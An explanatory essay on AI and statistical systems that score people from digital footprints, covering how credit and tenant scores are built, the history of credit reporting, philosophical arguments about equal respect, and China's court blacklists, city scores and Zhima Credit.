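# Risks of AI systems that rank individual human worth from digital footprints

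## What digital footprints are and how they become scores

A digital footprint is the records that a person's activity leaves behind, including posts, purchases, searches, locations, payments, and the technical data that phones and computers give off. People create some of it on purpose, as when they post in public. Much of the rest is a by-product of other activities, which shops, banks, phone companies, courts and advertisers keep in their databases. Companies and governments use software to turn these records into scores. A score is a number, rank or label that an organisation assigns to a person and uses to decide how to treat them. The most familiar is the American credit score, which helps lenders decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate.

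Profiling, the broader term, means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, whether or not it produces a single number. The European Union's AI Act bans some profiling as "social scoring", which roughly means rating people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them worse in unrelated settings or disproportionately. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* quotes the ban as covering evaluations based on social behaviour or on "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics".

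A known characteristic is one that somebody has recorded or that the person has stated, such as a date of birth or a past eviction. An inferred characteristic is one that a system concludes from other data, as when a lender's software treats repeated 4 a.m. phone calls as a sign of shift work. A predicted characteristic concerns something that has not happened yet, such as a missed payment next year. In practice, inferred and predicted characteristics overlap, because a label like "unreliable" both describes the person now and forecasts what they will do.

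### From trace to treatment

In an invented example of how a score is produced, Ines Moreau applies to rent a flat, and the letting agency buys a tenant score from a screening company. The figures are also invented, but the method is the one the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes for credit.

The screening company first collects Ines's application form, her credit record, the bank transactions she agreed to share, and the web form's log of when she filled it in. These records vary too much to compare with anyone else's, so the company turns them into features, which are questions with one short answer for every applicant. Several hundred card transactions become a single figure, the share of her credit limit in use. Model builders usually group such figures into ranges. This process loses some context. Ines has one late payment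 on file because a phone bill went astray while she was changing banks, but the feature records only that there was one.

Next the company fits a model to former tenants whose outcomes it knows, comparing what their files held at one date with what they had done by a later date. In credit scoring, the two dates are typically 18 to 24 months apart. A statistical procedure, usually logistic regression, then finds the weights that best separate the tenants who paid from those who did not. The procedure needs many examples of people who failed to pay, and a traditional rule of thumb in lending is at least 1,500. Builders can derive hundreds of features from a credit record, but many of these overlap, and a typical model keeps eight to fifteen. The builders also test the model on part of the sample they held back, so they can drop features that don't help predict outcomes in new cases.

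The result is a list of points, and the score is their sum.

| Feature | Points available | Ines | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in two years | none 210, one 160, more 90 | one | 160 |
| Share of credit limit in use | under 50% 150, 50–90% 120, over 90% 70 | 62% | 120 |
| Time at current address | over 3 years 140, 1–3 years 120, under 1 year 100 | 8 months | 100 |
| Monthly income | over 3.5 times the rent 160, 2.5–3.5 times 130, less 90 | 3 times | 130 |
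| Hour of application | daytime or evening 70, after midnight 50 | 1 a.m. | 50 |
| Total | | | 560 |

The points stand for odds. Logistic regression works with the logarithm of the odds, here the ratio of tenants who pay to tenants who do not, and adding on a logarithmic scale amounts to multiplying the odds themselves. Suppose the company scales its points so that 600 means odds of 20 to 1 and every further 40 points doubles them:

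odds = 20 × 2^((score − 600) / 40)

Ines's 560 then means odds of 10 to 1. Of every 100 applicants with her score, about 91 would pay their rent.

The agency has set its threshold at 600, so it turns her down. Without the stray phone bill she would have had 610.

People, not the regression, determined that outcome by making three choices that no amount of data could make for them. The first was the target, meaning what the score should capture. The agency wants "good tenants", which the company cannot measure, so it uses a proxy, a measurable substitute for the target. One candidate is full payment of rent. Another is eviction filings, which are easy to obtain because courts in many places publish them. But a filing depends on the landlord's behavior as well as the tenant's, and a landlord who goes to court after a week's delay will produce more bad tenants on paper than one who waits.

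Lenders face the same difficulty. Poon (2007), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, describes how analysts in the early decades of credit scoring had to decide how long a loan must run before it counted as "good" rather than just "not yet bad". A few months either way could change the answer. Lenders can also change what the score predicts. Kiviat (2019), in *Credit Scoring in the United States*, points out that a borrower who is likely to default may still bring in money through interest and fees, and that lenders have increasingly scored for profit since the mid-1990s. A borrower who often pays late fees can do badly on a default score but well on a profit score.

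The threshold for accepting a tenant depends on how much a failed tenancy costs the landlord compared with what a good one earns. If a failure costs 15 times as much, letting to Ines at odds of 10 to 1 loses money on average. If it costs 8 times as much, letting to her makes money. The calculation leaves out what Ines loses if she is refused, unless somebody decides to include it. In lending, according to the Federal Reserve Board, each firm sets its own cutoffs to suit its business strategy, and there is no universal standard for acceptable risk.

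How to act on the score is another separate choice. The agency could respond to Ines's 560 by refusing her, asking for a larger deposit, or phoning her about the late bill. It could also pass the score to an insurer or an employer, although the score wasn't designed for their use.

The influential law article *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) goes further, arguing that developers' values and biases enter at every step, from the choice of data to the groupings a model uses. This argument has some merit, since somebody at the screening company had to think of logging the hour at which Ines applied. Still, a test on held-back cases can show whether the hour predicts anything, but not how many reliable tenants a landlord may fairly turn away to avoid one who fails to pay.

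### From character reports to credit scores

Judging strangers from files is much older than computers. Until the early nineteenth century, American merchants gave credit to people they knew or who carried a letter of recommendation. This worked less and less well as trade spread inland. In 1841 Lewis Tappan, a New York silk wholesaler whom the panic of 1837 had nearly bankrupted, founded the Mercantile Agency to check on distant shopkeepers. *The Good Consumer* (Lauer, 2008) describes how it operated. Correspondents, most of them lawyers, reported on traders in their area in return for debt-collection work instead of pay. The agency had just over 300 correspondents in 1844 and more than 10,000 by the early 1870s. Clerks copied the reports into ledgers, and in the early years subscribers had to come to the office to hear a summary.

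The reports described the person. An 1852 entry describes Oliver Hutchins, a New York shoe dealer, as a "hard scrubbing" and industrious man who was out of debt. A sample report printed in a newspaper in 1856 covers Peter Mullen of Illinois. According to the report, he had kept the same store for thirty-five years, owned a heavily mortgaged lot in Chicago, had recently married his second wife, was "professionally a Methodist" and had a general reputation for honesty. Creditors later sorted such details into the "three C's": character, capacity (age, experience, past successes and failures) and capital. Character included work habits, local reputation, marriage, drinking and gambling. Subscribers wanted all these details to predict whether a trader would prosper and pay.

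Bureaus that covered ordinary shoppers followed in the 1870s and 1880s. In the 1930s, Kiviat recounts, the Chicago mail-order firm Spiegel and some lenders began to award points for occupation, marital status, race, income and neighbourhood, and to give credit to anyone whose total passed a set mark. The designers chose some of these items because they saw them as signs of moral character. In the early 1970s, one system was still giving 7 points to white applicants, 4 to Hispanic applicants and none to Black applicants.

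In 1941 David Durand, a doctoral student, tried a statistical method instead. He compared good and bad instalment loans from several dozen banks and finance companies, and found that the size of the down payment mattered more than income and that women were better risks than men. The industry largely ignored him. Lauer notes that a decade later the manual of the leading association of credit bureaus still ranked character above everything else.

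Fair, Isaac & Company, now called FICO, changed this. Two operations researchers founded the firm in California in 1956. It wrote to fifty large lenders about its idea and got one reply, from a finance company in St. Louis. By 1958 it had installed what Poon calls the first commercially produced credit scorecards. A clerk with no calculator asked each question, looked up the points for the answer on a printed card, wrote them down and then added them up. Clerks could add at the counter but had trouble multiplying. The table in Ines's case also adds up points. The firm also believed a scorecard was valid only for the population and loan product in its data, so it built a new one for each client.

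Computers and lending law loosened that tie between a score and its setting. In 1968 the head of a California bureau told a congressional committee that his firm could retrieve any of 20 million files in two minutes, and members thought he was joking. In the mid-1970s Congress banned the use of race, sex and marital status in lending. Regulators then treated "statistically sound" scoring as a way to decide without prejudice, and lenders adopted it partly to deflect charges of discrimination. Kiviat adds that postal codes could still act as proxies for race.

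Scorecards were usually built for a single lender until the end of the 1980s, when new scores based only on credit bureau records let lenders rank people they had never dealt with. The standard FICO score, from 300 to 850, ranks consumers by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. It leaves out income, occupation and marital history. Landlords, car insurers, utilities and hospitals have since adopted credit scores for their own purposes.

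By the 2010s, scoring had expanded to use digital footprints of all kinds. Data brokers, which are firms that gather and sell personal data, and online platforms held kinds of records that credit bureaus had never kept. Scores based on these records again took account of people's habits and circumstances, which the bureau scores had excluded. Citron and Pasquale described software that ranked job candidates by what their online activity suggested about their creativity and leadership, estimates of how someone would vote based on their cable-television use, and a card company that, according to a federal complaint, rated customers as riskier when they paid for marriage counselling, therapy or tyre repairs. New lenders considered when applicants used their phones and whether they filled in forms in capital letters. Fair Isaac built a score for whether patients would take their medicine, based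 partly on whether they owned a car.

### Asking a language model

All of these systems needed somebody to turn a person's life into columns of data first. A language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to produce more text, can take in prose without that step. If someone gives it Ines's bank statements, her emails to the agency and a letter from her last landlord, and asks how reliable a tenant she would be on a scale from 0 to 100, it will return a number with a paragraph of reasons. The explanation about the phone bill can now count in her favour, but anything else in the file can also count against her, including remarks of the kind that Tappan's correspondents sent in.

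A language model produces a score differently from a fitted model, although the two numbers look alike. Ines's 560 comes from a model fitted to a sample of former tenants, with an outcome that somebody defined and a table of weights that an auditor with access could read. A language model can answer "72" without a sample of tenants or any definition of the outcome beyond the word "reliable" in the question. The 72 does not mean that 72 such tenants in 100 would pay. Rewording the request may change the number, and the reasons given for it are also generated text, which may not match how the model produced it.

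A language model that simply gives its opinion works more like a loan officer than a statistical scorecard, though it costs much closer to what a scorecard does. The Federal Reserve Board contrasted statistical scoring with what it called judgmental systems, in which loan officers rely on their own experience and so differ in which factors they consider and how they trade them off. Scoring treated like cases alike and cost little more to run on a few million people than on a few hundred. Officers could catch an error in the file that a formula would miss, but their judgment was too expensive to use across a mass market.

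The screening company could close some of the gap by checking the language model's ratings of former tenants against what those tenants did, or by using the language model only to extract facts from letters as features for a fitted model. Both methods require past cases with known outcomes and a definition of a good tenant, which the company doesn't need if it just asks the language model for a rating.

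## Risk, character, usefulness and worth: when a score ranks people

When a letting agency asks a language model how "reliable" Ines Moreau is, it may want to know whether she will pay the rent, whether she is the sort of person who keeps promises, or how much money it would make from her. None of these measures how much Ines matters compared with other people. But a low enough score, used widely enough, can lead everyone she deals with to treat her as if she mattered less.

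| What the score is about | Question about Ines | What could show the answer to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Risk: the chance of an event | Will she miss a rent payment in the next two years? | Payment records of tenants with the same score |
| Character: a lasting trait | Is she honest? | Her conduct in many settings over many years |
| Usefulness: value to the scorer | How much will this agency earn from her? | The agency's accounts |
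| Worth: standing as a person | How much should her interests count? | Nothing in her records |

A risk score is the easiest to check, because the predicted event either happens or doesn't. A character score covers much more of a person's life, if character traits exist and somebody can measure them.

Usefulness depends on who is scoring, and a riskier person can be more useful, as with lenders' profit scores. In an invented example, a card company has two customers. Anna pays in full every month, brings in £40 a year in fees from shops and has a 1% chance of defaulting on £2,000. Ben carries a balance, pays £300 a year in interest and has an 8% chance of defaulting on the same amount. Anna is worth about £20 a year to the company (0.99 × 40 − 0.01 × 2,000) and Ben £116 (0.92 × 300 − 0.08 × 2,000). In *Seeing like a market*, the sociologists Fourcade and Healy (2017) give the harsher example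 of companies that may pay a lot for lists of people with gambling problems.

Worth is a person's moral standing, the weight that others ought to give their rights and interests. No repayment record could show that Ben's interests count nine-tenths as much as Anna's.

### Four hard cases

A score can take on a different meaning when someone new starts using it. Credit scores are meant to predict whether borrowers will repay, but an employer who checks one before hiring a warehouse worker isn't lending money. The employer could test whether people with low scores steal more or leave sooner, and then use the score to estimate those risks. Without such a test, the employer is treating the score as a sign of character. Fourcade and Healy observe that employers and landlords do treat credit reports as an indicator of an applicant's "trustworthiness". They also cite the sociologist Akos Rona-Tas,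 who points out that these "off-label" uses feed back into the score. For example, someone who loses a job and misses two card payments may fail the credit check for the next job, and then miss more payments.

A phone company that answers its most profitable customers first is ranking them by usefulness. A customer who waits forty minutes may feel insulted, but the company has judged only her spending, and she can usually go elsewhere. If a hospital used the same score to prioritize emergency calls, the score would still measure usefulness, but the hospital would be using it to decide whose suffering counts more.

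Emergency triage also ranks people, but it assumes that every life counts equally. A man with a blocked airway goes ahead of a man with a broken wrist because he will lose more by waiting. Their jobs and pasts do not affect the order, as they would if the hospital added points for employment or deducted them for a criminal record. Scores that count the years a patient can expect to live are harder to classify, because they concern a result of treatment but routinely rank old people and some disabled people lower.

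A "good citizen" score, which adds points for volunteering and subtracts them for unpaid fines and rude posts, predicts no particular event. Citizenship gives everyone who holds it the same rights, so ranking citizens as better or worse grades a status that is supposed to be equal, even though the score's designers might call it a measure of character or just a set of incentives. States also award medals for good conduct, but these do little harm to equality because people without a medal lose nothing, whereas a citizen score usually penalizes people at the bottom.

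### Respect that varies and respect that does not

Moralists hold that everyone is entitled to respect, yet people also think that some deserve it and others do not. As Lingle explains in *Rethinking Respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall addressed this puzzle in 1977 by arguing that the word covers two attitudes. Appraisal respect means thinking well of a person or of their good qualities of character, as when someone respects a colleague as a philosopher. Recognition respect is a disposition to give something its proper weight in deciding what to do, and to act accordingly. A neighbour who thinks Ines's decision to sell her car is foolish can still respect it in this second sense, just by not interfering.

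Applied to scores, the distinction supports this argument:

1. People owe one another recognition respect simply because they are persons, so they owe it equally.
2. Good or bad conduct can change only how much appraisal respect someone deserves.
3. A score built from a digital footprint reflects, at best, good or bad conduct.
4. No such score can therefore justify giving a person's rights or interests less weight.

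This still allows many kinds of ranking. Appraisal respect, as Pelser (2023) describes it, depends on the comparative value of people's excellences, so exam marks, prizes and references are not wrong in principle.

A critic can object that people stop keeping the two attitudes separate once they start measuring merit. Accominotti and Sauder (2026), in *The Making of Meritocratic Status Orders*, review research from several branches of sociology and argue that assessments of merit create status hierarchies, in which people see others as superior or inferior in value. Ranking people this way is also an old habit. Mordacci, in *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, argues that hierarchical respect is the fundamental kind and that the shift to equal respect came mainly from Enlightenment thinkers, especially Kant.

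Lingle raises a theoretical version of the worry. If the two attitudes have nothing in common, calling both "respect" is little more than a pun. She takes appraisal respect to be the basic form and derives the other from it. This does not make everyone's rights depend on merit, because on her account respecting someone is fundamentally valuing their perspective and being inclined to take it up, and a high opinion of their skill is only one ground for doing so. Respectful treatment is the conduct that normally expresses this attitude, though people can treat each other that way without having it.

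The sociological objection is about what people tend to do, so it does not refute a claim about what they owe each other. If grading merit often turns into grading persons, that is a reason to grade less. A bigger gap in the argument is that it does not settle what recognition respect requires. Nobody has a right to a particular flat, so an agency that refuses Ines because of her score need not wrong her, but it might wrong her by refusing to hear her explanation about the stray phone bill.

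### Not looking inside

Ian Carter, a political philosopher, asked in 2011 what makes people equal. People differ in strength and cleverness, and in the abilities that make someone a responsible agent, such as reflecting on their desires, setting goals and planning. If entitlements varied with those abilities, there would be a hierarchy of people, but if entitlements ignored abilities altogether, Carter saw no reason to deny them to cats and oysters.

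Fox (2020), in *Politics, Big Data and Opacity Respect*, sets out Carter's solution and applies it to governments that use algorithms. Carter borrows from John Rawls the idea of a range property, which something has if it falls anywhere within a given range. Being over 180 cm tall is one example, since people of 181 cm and 195 cm have it equally. The argument then goes as follows:

1. People have the abilities of an agent to different degrees, but everyone above a certain minimum is equally an agent.
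2. Agents have an interest in dignity, which depends on being able to keep parts of themselves from view.
3. Measuring how far above the minimum someone stands removes that cover, and encourages others to see a collection of faults instead of a person.
4. Treating people as equals therefore means not measuring it.

Carter calls this "opacity respect". The dignity he has in mind is the everyday kind that people protect by wearing clothes and shutting the bathroom door. Fox concludes that governments should neither commission nor use algorithms to find out how well citizens exercise these abilities, even to promote growth or welfare. Officials who come to see citizens as poor judges of their own interests will be tempted to run their lives for them, and have the power to do it.

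For scores, this means distinguishing conduct from capacity. Ines once paid late, and others may hold her responsible for that conduct. A label such as "low self-control", inferred from when she uses her phone, grades her as an agent, even if the label is accurate.

Taken strictly, the theory seems to forbid too much. Doctors judge whether patients can make decisions, teachers grade pupils, and employers want staff who can plan. Fox treats doctors and teachers as exceptions. Christopher Nathan objects that the theory rules out so many everyday assessments that it risks absurdity. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, Carter (2019) replies by distinguishing two versions of the duty. One binds only the state in its dealings with citizens. Under the other, individuals must leave only the basic abilities of an agent unexamined, while the state must leave some further abilities unexamined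 too.

Each version has a drawback. If only the state has the duty, a private screening company may infer whatever it likes about Ines's self-control. If everyone has it, somebody must decide which abilities are basic. Carter's list includes planning ahead, which a lender might want to know about.

Other critics ask why the minimum should matter more than the differences above it. Carter (2021) replies in *Basic Equality Revisited* that people can acknowledge these differences and still have moral reasons to base each other's status on the minimum alone.

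Fox also considers the objection that governments would be naive to ignore what research has found about human weakness. In 2009, for example, Milkman and colleagues found that people put documentaries and foreign-language films on their watch lists and leave them there, but watch action films and romantic comedies straight away. Such findings could improve policy without ranking anyone, because they describe people in general. A government can enrol all workers in a pension by default without learning which of them are bad at saving.

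### Keeping the parts of life apart

Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) offers an argument that does not require anyone to stop measuring. Walzer divides social life into spheres, such as politics, medicine, education and business, and accepts that people will be unequal within each one. The winner of an election has more political power than the loser. But winning should not bring her better medical care, better schools for her children or better business opportunities. Walzer calls this condition complex equality. It supports an argument against scores that travel:

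1. Each social good has a meaning for the people who share it, and that meaning sets the rule for distributing it, as need does for medical care.
2. As long as each good follows its own rule, people can be unequal in many ways without anyone standing above anyone else overall.
3. A score that wins or costs people something in an unrelated sphere joins these separate inequalities together.
4. Using scores like this creates the overall ranking that complex equality excludes.

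A review in The New York Review of Books called the theory a "relaxed and agreeable vision of social justice", in which people without a rowboat need not worry about other people's yachts.

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) builds a theory of privacy on Walzer's spheres. Under this theory, anyone who gathers or passes on information must follow the norms of the context it belongs to. A summary for Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology, gives the confidentiality rules of law and medicine as examples. A patient who tells her doctor about her drinking expects the doctor to tell a specialist if necessary, but not her landlord. If a credit bureau sends Ines's file to an employer, the transfer can violate contextual integrity even if she gets the job. Walzer would object once the employer turned her down because of her debts.

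Scorers can reply that information from one part of life often predicts what happens in another. If people who pay their bills on time also have fewer car accidents, an insurer that ignores payment records must charge these safer drivers more to cover the rest. The shared meaning of car insurance doesn't obviously rule out using those records. *The Adjudicating Citizen* (1999) uses medical care and social security to argue that the idea of self-contained spheres is too restrictive to explain even Walzer's own concern with equality. Arneson (1990), in *Against "Complex Equality"*, sees Walzer as trying to rescue equality from its critics by redefining it. Under the new definition, someone who comes last in every sphere by that sphere's own rules seems to have no complaint.

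*The Adjudicating Citizen* suggests fixing this by having citizens decide where the boundaries lie, with complex equality as their aim. They could then weigh the link between unpaid bills and accidents against the combined harm to someone whose one unpaid bill counts against them with an insurer, at a letting agency and in a job interview. An insurer's own figures would not show that combined harm. Legislators have drawn some such boundaries, including the EU rule against worse treatment in unrelated settings.

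In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) points out another difficulty: bare GPS coordinates appear to have no meaning, so the norms don't cover them. Yet the coordinates can reveal that Ines spends every Thursday at a cancer clinic. To protect her, the norms must cover what a company infers as well as what it collects.

### What scores do for strangers

All three arguments count much more against broad rankings of persons than against scoring in general, which has benefits. Mortgage applicants once depended on a bank manager who knew them. As Schneier recalls in *Replacing Judgment with Algorithms* (2016), that system was open to discrimination and to an old-boy network. It also kept loans local, while an applicant with a credit score can go to any mortgage lender in the country. Fourcade and Healy compare the score to the letter of introduction that gentlemen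 once carried abroad. Newcomers to a town and people the local manager disliked have the most to gain from credit scoring.

Abolishing scores would only return lending decisions to loan officers and their prejudices. People with no credit record do badly under both systems because lenders have little information about them. A score that counts rent and phone payments could get them a first loan. In *Classification Situations*, Fourcade and Healy describe the American credit market as both a levelling force that took in people it had previously excluded and a source of new social differences. Scores let mortgage lenders charge risky borrowers more instead of turning them away, so some people gained access on poor terms. The very poorest, who live mostly on cash, often remained excluded.

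These benefits come from scores with a narrow purpose. A mortgage lender needs to know whether strangers will repay their debts, but does not need to judge them as people.

### How a position comes to look deserved

In *Seeing like a market*, Fourcade and Healy mainly argue that scores make people's social position look morally deserved. Databases record behaviour, and most people assume that behaviour comes from choice. A score computed from behaviour therefore seems to measure how well someone has chosen, and the impartial method makes it hard to dispute. But the records leave out luck. If one student misses a payment because of illness and another student's parents step in to pay, the first looks like a bad payer and the second looks like a good one.

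The two sociologists call the advantages that people draw from their digital records "übercapital", and say that others routinely treat it as a sign of superiority. They also give an example of how classification by place can work. One of them had a card refused at a petrol station in a poor part of Oakland, and the clerk blamed the station's location. The card worked in Berkeley a few minutes later.

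*Categories All the Way Down* (2017) argues that people repeatedly turn measures into "classifications of essential worth" and then base new measures on those classifications. Lenders, for instance, choose a cutoff on a continuous scale and call the borrowers on one side "prime" and those on the other "subprime". Another firm can then use the label as though it named a type of person.

Fourcade and Healy offered a theory with examples. They did not measure whether people with low scores believe they deserve them, or whether other people think so. They conceded that they had only fragments of a possible future, that übercapital existed mainly as a potential, and that a person's various scores do not combine into a single score. Some of the obstacles they saw have since shrunk. Companies then held many chats, calls and images that they could not analyse well, and AI models can now analyse much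 of this material.

### A test for rankings of worth

A score can work as a ranking of worth even if nobody intended it to. Four features show how close it comes.

Scores differ in the breadth of the data behind them. A lender that looks at debts is studying someone as a borrower, while a company that combines purchases, friendships, posts and movements is studying their whole life and leaves them little they can keep private.

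The range of decisions a score affects matters more than the range of data behind it. A score that affects one decision doesn't change a person's standing elsewhere, while one that governs access to loans, jobs, housing and travel amounts to a rank, even if it uses narrow data. A score with a narrow use can still have grave consequences. For example, a triage score can determine whether someone lives, though it applies only to the order of treatment.

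Persistence concerns whether people can leave a score behind. When a score stays with someone for decades, whatever they do, their past conduct is treated as a permanent fact about who they are.

Moral language is another sign that a score ranks people. Calling someone "untrustworthy" instead of "likely to miss a payment" describes the person rather than an event, and encourages others to use the score for purposes nobody has tested.

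| Score | Data | Consequences | Persistence | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score, for loans only | Debts and payments | Access to loans and their price | Years | Risk |
| Credit score, also for jobs, housing and insurance | Debts and payments | Many parts of life | Years, longer if a low score costs someone work | Trustworthiness |
| Customer value, for phone queues | One company's sales records | Time on hold | As long as the person is a customer | Profit, or tiers such as "Gold" |
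| Emergency triage | Symptoms | Order of treatment | One visit | Urgency |
| "Good citizen" score | Conduct in general | Many parts of life | No fixed end | Virtue |

No single feature is enough to make a score a ranking of worth. A medical record is broad and lasts a lifetime, but doctors do not use it to decide who may rent a flat. A score can also do well on all four features and still be inaccurate or discriminatory. The clearest warning sign is broad consequences combined with persistence or moral language. By that standard, a credit score that employers, landlords and insurers all consult comes close to a ranking of worth, although its makers designed it for lenders.

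## Social credit in China: blacklists, city scores and private ratings

"Social credit system" is the official name for a loose collection of Chinese policies that record whether companies, people and government bodies obey the law and keep their promises. China does not give every citizen a single score that rises with good deeds and falls with bad ones, though many people outside the country believe it does. The idea of such a score helped to inspire the EU's ban on social scoring. The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, calls the national score a myth, and MERICS's *China’s social credit score* adds that the main plans for the system did not refer to scoring individuals on a large scale.

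The popular picture mixes up several systems that different organisations run for different purposes.

| System | Run by | Covers | Affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulter list | The courts | People and companies that have not obeyed court judgments | Travel, spending, jobs, borrowing |
| City scores | Some city governments | Residents, now mostly volunteers | Small perks |
| Zhima (Sesame) Credit | Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba | Users of the payment app Alipay who opt in | Deposits, rentals |
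| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | Police in Xinjiang | The region's population, above all Uyghurs and other Muslims | Questioning, detention |

### The courts' list of debtors

The Supreme People's Court launched its online blacklist in 2013, with about 32,000 names, because many people who lost lawsuits did not pay. In a hypothetical case, a restaurant owner named Chen Hao owes a supplier 80,000 yuan (about $11,500). The supplier sues and wins, Chen misses the payment deadline, and the supplier asks the court to enforce the judgment. The court orders Chen to declare his assets and searches bank and property records for them. If he can pay but refuses, or if he hides assets, the court can put him on the list. The entry records an unpaid judgment and requires no inference about Chen's character, although the list's usual English name, the "dishonest" list, implies one.

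The court then publishes Chen's name and part of his identity card number. Chen can no longer buy plane tickets, high-speed rail tickets or luxury goods, and transport authorities and financial institutions help to enforce the restrictions, as Cao explains in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (2026). He also cannot serve as a company executive, according to China Daily's *Blacklist forces 2.5m to comply with court orders* (2018). Some phone companies play a recorded message about the debt to anyone who calls a listed person, according to IBTimes UK's *China Has 8.3M People Who Can't Repay Their Debts*. Some debtors told reporters that they had trouble buying food because they could not use payment apps and many shops refused cash (VOA, 2023).

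The restrictions are easier to evade than this suggests. Cao describes a debtor surnamed Gu, from Jiangsu province, who made 25 trips abroad while restricted and spent 300,000 yuan on travel, massage parlours and donations to video game streamers. His own account was frozen, so he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to WeChat, a messaging and payment app. He was one of 4,461 people whom Chinese courts convicted in 2025 of refusing to comply with judgments.

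People usually get off the list by paying or reaching a settlement with the creditor. By May 2018, the courts had added a total of 10.59 million names, and 2.46 million people had complied. That is roughly one person for every four names, but these figures do not show how many would have paid without being listed.

The number of people on the list grew from 5.7 million in early 2020 to 8.54 million in December 2023, about 1% of working-age adults, according to Financial Times figures repeated by VOA. It fell in 2024 for the first time in a decade, according to China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* (2025). Court figures relayed by the trading platform Webull show 2.457 million new entries and 2.821 million removals that year. New entries were down 23.4% on 2023, but the list shrank by only about 364,000, or roughly 4%. In the first half of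 2025 the courts added 1.033 million names and removed 1.116 million, according to GMT8 Press' *Supreme Court* (2025). The list shrank by 5.2% in 2025 as a whole, according to the Supreme People's Court's annual report to the legislature, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026). IBTimes UK put the total at 8.3 million in 2025, so it probably ended that year a little below 8 million.

A court official told Cao that the fall was a "positive signal" that enforcement was working. Some evidence supports this, since the share of civil judgments obeyed without enforcement rose by 2.7 percentage points in 2025. But the courts also changed whom they list. Since 2024 the Supreme People's Court has told judges to separate debtors who will not pay from those who cannot, GMT8 Press reports. Judges now keep people with no assets off the list and give others a grace period. Enforcement cases were rising while the list shrank,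 and courts closed about 16% more of them in 2025 than in 2024. The new policy therefore probably explains much of the fall. It also suggests that courts had been publicly calling people dishonest when they were only too poor to pay.

Debtors without assets can still end up on a separate list that restricts their spending. Chambers' *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, explains that people on this list cannot travel first class, stay in expensive hotels, or buy property or luxury vehicles. China has no nationwide personal bankruptcy law that would let these debtors start again. The city of Shenzhen has been trialling personal bankruptcy since 2021, but its court had settled only 350 cases by the end of 2024.

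### Limits on lists and penalties

Many regulators keep blacklists of their own, mostly of companies. For years they had wide discretion over what counted as untrustworthy and how to punish it. MERICS's *China’s Social Credit System in 2021* warned of an acute risk that "credit" would become an arbitrary term, with disproportionate punishments attached.

The central government has since tried to restrain them, while also extending the system. In March 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a guideline it had issued with the Communist Party. Its 23 measures call for a system that covers "all types of entities" under unified rules. China Daily reported that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency in charge, conceded at the time that the existing rules were inconsistent and warned against collecting too much information. *China's Social Credit System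 in 2025*, a guide by the marketing consultancy ChoZan, adds that penalties must have a legal basis and be proportionate, and that agencies must notify people beforehand and let them appeal.

The main tool for holding agencies to this is a pair of national lists. One sets out which records count as public credit information, and the other sets out which penalties agencies may attach to them. The penalty list had a 2025 edition, and GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026) reported in April 2026 that the commission had reissued both lists, with 13 categories of information and 14 penalties. A fixed list prevents local officials from inventing new punishments for, say, jaywalking, but it does not make each listed penalty fair.

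The other change concerns "credit repair", the procedure for removing a bad record. The State Council's *China rolls out plan to improve credit repair system* (2025) summarises a plan under which someone who has met their legal obligations applies through a national website, Credit China, with proof and a written promise to behave. The responsible agency has three working days to decide, and the applicant should hear back within ten. People can also object to a record they think is wrong. The NDRC turned the plan into binding rules in November 2025, and they took effect on 1 April 2026. According to *Corporate Reputation in China*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, the rules sort bad records into three levels of severity, each with its own publication period. The most serious level includes very large fines and lost licences.

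China has no single law governing social credit. The government published a draft law for comment on 14 November 2022, and CMS found no further news of it. The legislature has still not passed it, so most of the safeguards rest on documents that the government can rewrite on its own.

Officials focus mainly on businesses. In April 2026, Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) announced unified rules for rating companies, partly to help small firms get loans. The State Council has not announced anything similar for individuals.

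### City scores

The schemes closest to the popular picture of social credit are local. *Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory*, a 2018 article by the journalist Simina Mistreanu, describes the best known, in the coastal city of Rongcheng in Shandong province. Each of the city's 740,000 adult residents started with 1,000 points. They lost 5 points for a traffic ticket and gained 30 for a city-level award, such as one for heroism or for helping their family through unusual hardship. They could also gain points by volunteering or giving to charity. Each resident's total determined their grade, from A+++ down to D. Those with the top grades could rent public bicycles without a deposit, get about $50 off their heating each winter, and borrow on better terms.

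In Rongcheng, one award made up for six traffic tickets. These weights reflected officials' own view of how much each kind of conduct mattered, and no outcome could show them to be wrong, whereas the weights in a credit score can be checked against whether borrowers repay.

Other places went further, such as Suining in Jiangsu province, which reportedly deducted points from residents who petitioned the government, according to MERICS. The trials gradually became controversial within China, and in July 2019 an NDRC spokesperson said that cities could use personal scores to reward people but not to punish them. Some cities then switched to reward-only schemes, and others never launched the ones they had planned.

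The political scientist Genia Kostka counted more than 40 local trials around 2018, though not all of them gave residents a score. Most of the voluntary trials had few participants. In *The Diplomat* in 2021, Reilly, Lyu and Robertson reported that about 15% of residents had activated an account in Hangzhou, 5% in Xiamen and 1.5% in Wuhu. These figures are old and cover only three cities, but they fit with how little a resident may lose by ignoring such a scheme, such as a discount on a library deposit or a bus fare.

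### Zhima Credit

Zhima Credit, or Sesame Credit, began in 2015 as a feature of Alipay. It gives users a score from 350 to 950 based on five kinds of information: credit history, ability to meet commitments, personal details, behaviour and preferences, and social connections. Ant has not published the formula, but Li Yingyun, Zhima's technology director, told the magazine Caixin in 2015 that someone who played video games for ten hours a day would count as idle, while someone who often bought nappies was probably a parent and so more likely to be responsible. Nineteenth-century credit reporters similarly judged people's character by their drinking and marriages.

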